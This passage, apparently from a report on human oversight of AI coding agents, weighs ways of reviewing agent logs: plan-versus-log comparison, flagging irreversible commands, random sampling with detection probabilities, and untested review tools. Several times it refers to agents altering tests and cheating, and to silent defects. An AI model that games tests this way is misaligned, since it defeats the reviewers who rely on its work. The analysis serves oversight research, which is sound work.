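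A reviewer who compares the plan with the log in this way has to explain each difference, which seems more likely to expose a problem than reading an account that plays down the differences. But there may be far too many differences to explain. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the median plan had six steps and the median log had 59 actions. On average, 87% of the agents' actions had no counterpart in the plan, so an interface that highlighted all of these actions would highlight most of the log.

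Starting with unplanned actions that are hard to undo would be more practical. Of the 355,942 actions in the collection, 1,148 (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder. That is about one for every five sessions, few enough for a person to read. The test edit would not be among them, so a reviewer would have to add it to the list. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study had no human participants, and their proposals remain untested.

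### Reading a random sample

The fourth method is to read some complete logs chosen at random. It is slow, but no model decides what the reviewer sees. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of logs, the chance that a random sample of n logs contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of logs, a reviewer who reads 50 logs has a 39% chance of seeing it, and one who reads 300 has a 95% chance. Reading 300 logs takes 200 hours at forty minutes each. If the behaviour occurs in only 0.1% of logs, reading 300 gives a 26% chance of seeing it.

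These figures assume that the reader recognises every case. In the experiments above, people recognised about half of the wrong answers and fixed fewer than half of the silent defects. If a reader recognises a share d of the cases, p in the formula becomes p × d. If d is one half, someone who reads 300 logs has a 78% chance of finding a behaviour present in 1% of logs, and would need to read about 600 for a 95% chance.

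| Logs read | Reader recognises every case | Reader recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 22% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 600 | 99.8% | 95% |

These probabilities don't apply to a developer's spot checks, because the formula works only if every log has the same chance of being selected. Someone who checks the risky tasks may find more problems per hour than someone who checks a random sample, but can't calculate how many remain in the tasks they skipped. A team can use both methods if it keeps the two sets of results separate.

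### Tools without a test on reviewers

Sun and colleagues use their five research tasks with Codex to illustrate how the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph can support oversight, but no comparison group reviewed the same work without the graph.

Without a comparison group, nobody can tell what reviewers would have found anyway. Codex attempted each task once without the review, but one run of each kind is weak evidence even about Codex. If it noticed the saved results in half of its runs, with or without the review, there would still be a 25% chance that it noticed them only in the run with the review, which would look like a benefit. People choosing cases to illustrate a tool also tend to pick ones where it seemed to help.

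Several other aids have not been tested by comparing reviewers who use them with reviewers who do not. ATLAS's developers have planned user studies but not run them. Transect's results concern how consistently models label a run. Hodoscope's results come from its developers' own searches and from calculations of how soon a reviewer would reach the first case of cheating. Specialists rated the quality of TraceSIR's reports but did not use them to look for faults.

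A direct experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could take logs in which they know an agent altered a test, mix them with ordinary ones, and give reviewers equal time with and without the aid. They would need to count false alarms as well as faults found, and ask reviewers after each log how confident they are. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 70% in the share of faults found, they would need roughly 90 readings of faulty logs with the aid and 90 without it, nearly four times as many as in the third Magentic-UI study.
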